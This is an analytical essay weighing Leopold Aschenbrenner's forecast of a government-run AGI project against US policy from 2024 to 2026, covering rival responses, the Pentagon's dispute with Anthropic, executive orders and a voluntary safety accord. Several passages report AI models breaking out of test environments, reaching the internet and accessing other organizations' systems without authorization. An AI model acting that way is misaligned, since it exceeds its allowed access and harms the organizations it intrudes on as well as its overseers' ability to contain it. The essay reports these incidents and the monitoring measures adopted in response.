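The economist Tyler Cowen responded to the June order by listing limits on state power in Marginal Revolution's *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium* (2026). The government needs the main AI companies to stay in business and wants them to go public successfully. It wants to use access to American models as a tool of foreign policy, so it can't simply withhold them. It has to stay ahead of China, but a ban on foreigners makes it harder for labs to recruit some of their best people. A citizens-only rule for using a model is hard to enforce, because foreigners can fake citizenship or hire a willing American. Models that anyone can download also keep improving. Cowen wrote that the government can't nationalize these companies and then run them effectively.

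Cowen discloses in *A Dangerous Turn in AI* that he is on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board. Even so, his list explains well why Washington might back away from strict controls after imposing them. It is less persuasive as a reason to think Washington won't impose them, since all of these limits existed when it issued the order. Cowen himself listed "Leopold" among those whose status the episode had raised. He gives no argument for his claim about running the labs, but an obvious one is that much of a lab's knowledge is in its employees' heads, and they can quit.

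On Aschenbrenner's schedule, The Project starts before the intelligence explosion, when the government will still need the labs' researchers. Later, if AI has automated most of the labs' jobs, as he expects, a government that held the weights, the code and the data centers might not need the people who built them. But waiting until then would mean stepping in at the very end, which he considers far more chaotic. The government would also still need experts who could tell whether the automated researchers were trustworthy, and most of those experts currently work at the labs.

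### How rivals might respond

An American project would also have to survive China's reaction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a project in which the government uses the Defense Production Act to send chips to a compound in the desert. Satellites could easily see the compound, and a large share of the top researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals. The paper argues that China would not wait for the United States to gain a monopoly on power or lose control of its AI. China might start with espionage, then secretly corrupt training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on power and cooling systems, and as a last resort bomb data centers.

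*Superintelligence Strategy* calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that building underground wouldn't help much, because construction could take three to five times as long and saboteurs could strike before it was finished. It expects that such a superintelligence project would most often end in extreme escalation.

Katzke and Futerman argue against Aschenbrenner from his own assumptions. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage and governments understand this, an American project threatens China's survival and gives China reason to attack it early. The United States could avoid this risk only if China didn't grasp what was at stake, which contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed; if the project stayed secret, which is implausible for a trillion-dollar cluster; or if China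 thought it could win the race itself, which means that an American victory is uncertain. They conclude that both countries would prefer mutual restraint to a race if each could verify what the other was doing.

Hendrycks and colleagues make a strong argument against a race for military dominance, but it applies to private labs as well. If China fears American superintelligence, it has reason to sabotage OpenAI whether or not the Pentagon is involved. A government project would signal military intent more clearly and give China a single obvious target. For Aschenbrenner, the danger of attack is a reason for the state to get involved. Neither he nor they can say much about how likely China is to attack, since that depends on what Chinese leaders believe about superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues are also quick to assume that each country would understand the other's limits. *Superintelligence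 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, more likely to become a war.

### What to prepare

Aschenbrenner concludes in *Situational Awareness* that if The Project is coming anyway, it should come early. A couple of years' notice would give the government time to improve security, brief key officials and build a working merged lab. He considers most other disputes about AI governance minor compared with whether the project will be competent, and complains that hardly anyone has worked on that question. During the Manhattan Project, Congress as a whole and even the vice president didn't know what was being built. To avoid repeating this, he suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

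He also wants two international agreements. Under the first, close allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would pool resources with the United States, as Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed at Quebec to do for the atomic bomb. These allies would also act as a check on how the United States used its power. The second would set up his nonproliferation regime and commit the countries that joined to safety measures.

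Hastings-Woodhouse does part of the work that Aschenbrenner thought was neglected, without endorsing a project. She proposes a board of technical experts that Congress would empower to block the training of new models, a formal channel for staff to dissent, and rules that let both engineers and leaders stop work in an emergency. She also wants leaders to stay willing to abandon the race if they find they can't build AGI safely. Her proposals address Aschenbrenner's example of an ambiguous safety test better than he does, because they settle in advance who can order a delay.

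Much of this preparation, such as better security and informed officials, would be useful even if The Project never started and the labs stayed separate. But building a merged lab early is a good idea only if a merger is both inevitable and tolerable.

### Does preparing for a race cause one?

Critics argue that Aschenbrenner's forecast could also help start the race it describes. Officials who believe the nation's survival depends on reaching AGI first will race even if no serious competitor exists. If Washington then merges its labs, Beijing may respond by merging its own, which would seem to confirm the original fear. Forethought thinks this response is likely enough that centralizing might not increase the American lead at all.

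A related criticism comes from securitization theory, which holds that a danger becomes a security issue when someone with authority persuades an audience that it threatens their survival and so justifies breaking the normal rules. This doesn't depend only on how much harm the danger does. If a power station near a border killed ten people a year in the neighboring country, nobody would expect that country to bomb it, but a missile that killed five might well provoke an attack. One critic of *Situational Awareness* counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity", and argued that this framing justifies emergency measures against China while making a pause or a shared project almost unthinkable.

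The critic relied on Nathan Sears, who studied ten cases of threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. Sears found that great powers tended not to deal with such threats successfully when concern for national survival outweighed concern for humanity. This is suggestive, but intense rivalry could have caused both the nationalist language and the failure to cooperate. Counting words is also crude, since Aschenbrenner devotes a whole chapter to controlling superhuman AI. The worry about pauses is more convincing. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use part of its lead for safety, but Forethought points out that slowing down would be politically harder if the project's purpose were to beat China, even with a larger lead.

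Forethought's main objection is that one project would concentrate power. Rival labs have the expertise to notice a competitor's misconduct and a reason to expose it, and they compete to sell their best models to the public. A single project would have neither check. It would also be closer to the White House than several labs could be, since there is only one president to deal with. Its founders could write safeguards into its rules, but a later government could remove those safeguards more easily than it could remove several independent companies.

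Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, but it stresses that this is very uncertain. It also thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement is larger than the difference between the two arrangements. As one compromise, it suggests a central project that only trains and tests the basic models, then shares them with private companies to adapt and sell. This would keep the guarded site and secure weights that Aschenbrenner wants, while giving the project much less control over how people use AI.

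The 2003 invasion of Iraq suggests how a frightened government might choose among such plans. From the late 1990s, one faction of the Republican foreign-policy establishment argued for removing Saddam Hussein. Before September 11, 2001, it was competing with other factions in the Bush administration. Iraq had no part in the attacks, but the faction's plan prevailed after them because it fit the new mood and its supporters held senior posts. The public had not been demanding an invasion before the administration began to argue for one.

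An AI disaster could likewise lead to a policy that has little to do with its cause. A terrorist attack using AI might empower officials who worry mainly about China, or ones who worry mainly about losing control of AI. Merging several AI labs would be harder than invading Iraq in one respect, because nobody has done it yet, whereas the government already had an army and knew how to use it. But if officials choose from whatever plans are ready, the details that Aschenbrenner left as "a story for another day" matter a great deal, including who could stop a training run and what would happen to the rival labs.

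## How the forecast compares with Washington's actions from 2024 to 2026

By early December 2026, most of the technical events that Aschenbrenner thought would alarm Washington had happened, roughly on his schedule. The government's response was much smaller than he predicted, though his window for The Project runs to the end of 2028.

| What he predicted | By when | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
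| AI earns big tech companies over $100 billion a year | 2025/26 | Yes if chip sales count; unclear for any one company that sells AI itself |
| AI beats PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025/26 | Yes |
| AI hacks critical systems autonomously | No firm date | Partly: models broke into outside systems unprompted |
| The discovery of Chinese infiltration of the labs alarms Congress | No firm date | No public discovery on that scale |
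| Washington turns somber and debates a Manhattan Project for AGI | 2026/27 | Partly |
| Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | No firm date | No |
| The leading labs merge | No firm date | No |
| The core researchers move to a secure site | Late 2026 to 2028 | No |
| Democracies form a coalition to build superintelligence | No firm date | No |

### The triggers

The revenue milestone is hard to judge. Nvidia's data-center business, which mostly sells AI chips, passed $100 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, but Aschenbrenner had companies like Google and Microsoft in mind. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

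There is much less doubt about problem-solving. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, and in November the Riemann hypothesis was proved, also with AI. Few mathematics PhDs could have done either.

AI models have also hacked systems that nobody told them to hack. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which their models also went beyond the tests. These cases only partly fit Aschenbrenner's "autonomously hacking critical systems", because he imagined a demonstration terrifying enough to persuade officials that AI was a decisive weapon. An accident during a safety test is more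 likely to persuade them that the labs are careless.

### A Manhattan Project in name

An official body called for a Manhattan Project for AGI earlier than Aschenbrenner expected. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI the top recommendation of its annual report. It recommended that the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies, much like the contractor version of The Project. Congress did not create the program. Aschenbrenner had made the same comparison five months before the report, so he may have influenced the recommendation.

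The Trump administration described AI development as a race but left it to companies. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration treated winning as an economic and national security imperative and proposed to win by accelerating private innovation and building infrastructure, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*.

In November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order required the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific data into a platform for AI research. The department soon had cooperation agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But Genesis is meant to speed up science with AI, and it doesn't put the government in charge of building AGI. The labs joined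 as partners and kept training their own models elsewhere. Counting official mentions of the Manhattan Project would therefore overstate the accuracy of Aschenbrenner's forecast.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government came closest to commandeering a lab's model in February 2026. Anthropic's Claude was already running on classified networks, and the military had used it in the raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. But Anthropic's contracts ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion.

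Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until that Friday to agree. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Hegseth threatened that the Pentagon would otherwise either cut ties with the company and declare it a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act to make it tailor its model to the military's needs.

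Anthropic refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. He also offered to help the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) move to another supplier.

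Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic. The company received the Pentagon's formal notice of the designation on March 4, and two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts and did not affect the vast majority of customers. Hegseth and Trump tried to go further, with Trump banning Anthropic across the government and Hegseth ordering military contractors to stop doing any business with it.

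The courts have split over this. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, blocked both of those broader orders and struck down a designation Hegseth had made under one law. She considered it unlawful retaliation (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The company puts its losses from the March designation at billions of dollars (Defense News 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

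The majority's reasoning is close to Aschenbrenner's argument about the chain of command. He thought officials would refuse to let a chief executive decide how the most powerful military technology works, and in this case they did. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing functions the department considered authorized (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

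Aschenbrenner expected the government to bring labs like Anthropic into The Project, but Hegseth removed Claude from the Pentagon's systems without getting the unrestricted version he had demanded. He could accept that because other labs also build capable models. A military that can switch suppliers has less need to take one over, so competition among the labs may make The Project less likely. That would change if one lab got so far ahead that the Pentagon couldn't do without it.

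### Mythos and the June orders

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organizations. This is the kind of demonstration Aschenbrenner had in mind. The White House responded on June 2, when Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The order prioritizes AI-enabled cyber defense and sets up classified tests of AI models, according to AGORA's summary, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

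The order also lets the government vet the most advanced models before their release, but only if developers agree. Newsday reports that Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. An earlier draft called for access 90 days before release. The final version shortens that to a month, which Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) presents as a concession to business.

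The government was much less accommodating when it barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models that same month. Anthropic briefly turned both models off for everyone, which went further than the government had demanded. The ban is the best evidence so far that officials will override a lab's commercial interests when they are frightened enough. It also fits badly with the coalition of democracies Aschenbrenner predicted, because a ban on all foreign nationals excludes British and Japanese people as well as Chinese people.

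### From the September alarm to the December deadlines

Alarm about AI grew in September 2026 as the labs disclosed more hacking by their own models. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls these incidents the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. In a leaked prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. On September 29, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

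Congress was still debating what to do about AI. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models so that lawmakers could see it while they worked on their own rules. The White House had already proposed that Congress override state AI laws without creating any new regulatory bodies, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

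On the day of the Times report, the president responded to the alarm by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Trump now calls all AI "super intelligence," so the title doesn't mean that the White House expects superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's sense.

The signatories agreed to set up four layers of control for frontier models:

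1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor who checks them independently.
4. A committee of independent board members who oversee the rest.

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". The text leaves room to turn the measures into law later.

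Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials. None of its announced duties involves building AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton leads the task force, which will coordinate federal AI efforts and answers to Trump and his chief of staff. The other members include the vice president and the secretaries of defense and the Treasury, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Clayton said he also wanted to prevent overregulation that stifles innovation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

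The task force adopted its charter on October 15, and its report is due 120 days later, in mid-February 2027. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of models.

On December 3 the task force met the six companies and announced dates for their September pledges. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place by December 31. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have a board committee review its compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*,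 notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Nine weeks after the accord, the government had obtained a schedule for voluntary audits. Within the same amount of time after the federal government declared a COVID emergency, Congress had passed the CARES Act and most governors had ordered people to stay at home.

### Who wants the government to do more

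Some politicians want much stronger action, but the best-known proposal would have the government take control of frontier AI to prevent the superintelligence that The Project is supposed to produce. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. As the magazine Reason described it in November, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law.

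Aschenbrenner assumed that frightened officials would want to win a race, and his forecast largely leaves out the possibility that they would want to forbid the technology instead. Sanders and Casar are alarmed and want to forbid it, so even a complete wake-up wouldn't determine which policy the government chooses.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman has called for the government to nationalize the AI companies. Sacks has warned that the labs are inviting nationalization, which treats it as a punishment they should try to avoid. Neither statement is a plan to merge the labs at a guarded site.

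### Has Washington woken up?

On one reading, the wake-up has begun. In 2024 the government mostly held hearings and collected voluntary promises. In 2026 it threatened to commandeer a model, cut a leading lab off from its defense business, shut foreigners out of two products and put the director of national intelligence in charge of AI policy. The Super Intelligence Force resembles the Advisory Committee on Uranium, which also began with a study and little urgency. On this view, the small steps of late 2026 are as poor a guide to what comes next as the $8 billion COVID bill was in early March 2020.

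The course of events counts against this reading. The COVID response grew as the news got worse, and if officials were becoming more frightened of AI, the government should likewise have demanded more each time. Instead, the White House cut its requested review period from 90 days to a month after Mythos had shown what such models could do, and it responded to the failures of September with self-policing.

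A second reading is that Washington is awake to AGI but prefers private development. If so, the last step of Aschenbrenner's argument, in which the government takes control, fails even though officials accept much of the rest. Trump has said that AI will eclipse the Industrial Revolution and has promised not to "stifle" it. His administration treats leadership in AI as a matter of national security and has concluded that the country will keep its lead through fast-moving private companies. Aschenbrenner thought the government would have to step in "regardless of the Administration", but so far this administration's preferences seem to have mattered a great deal.

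The second reading does not explain the coercion well. An administration that simply trusted private developers would not have threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act or forced it to cut off foreign customers. Washington seems to want private companies to build AI, but also to be able to overrule them when it chooses. This is closer to the gradual extension of control that *Soft Nationalization* predicted than to The Project or a free market.

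Washington also probably isn't awake in the sense Aschenbrenner meant. He predicted that officials would be scared and would see superintelligence as the most important national security challenge since the atomic bomb. In December the White House announced that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". That may well be accurate, but it doesn't sound like a statement from a government that expects the whole US arsenal to become obsolete in a few years. If officials don't yet believe this, the last step of his argument is still untested.

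The third reading is that it is too early to judge the forecast. Aschenbrenner allowed that the shocks of 2025 and 2026 might not fully persuade the government, and he expected agents that automate cognitive jobs to do so if they didn't. The atomic bomb project also started slowly, and about two years of his forecast window remain. A secret project could already exist, though Congress could hardly appropriate trillions of dollars for it without being noticed.

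This is the safest reading, but it explains very little, since almost any government response short of The Project would fit it. AI has kept roughly to Aschenbrenner's schedule, and officials who had seen triggers such as autonomous hacking and superhuman mathematics still settled for voluntary audits. That should lower confidence in the wake-up thesis somewhat, even before the window closes. If AI had progressed more slowly than he expected, a slow political response would have been little evidence about his theory of government.

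Of the three, the preference for private development fits the record best so far, if "private" allows for occasional heavy-handed orders. The task force's February report will be a modest test of it. A recommendation for compulsory licensing or a federal development program would be a real change from the policy of 2026, while a recommendation for more standards and audits would continue it.
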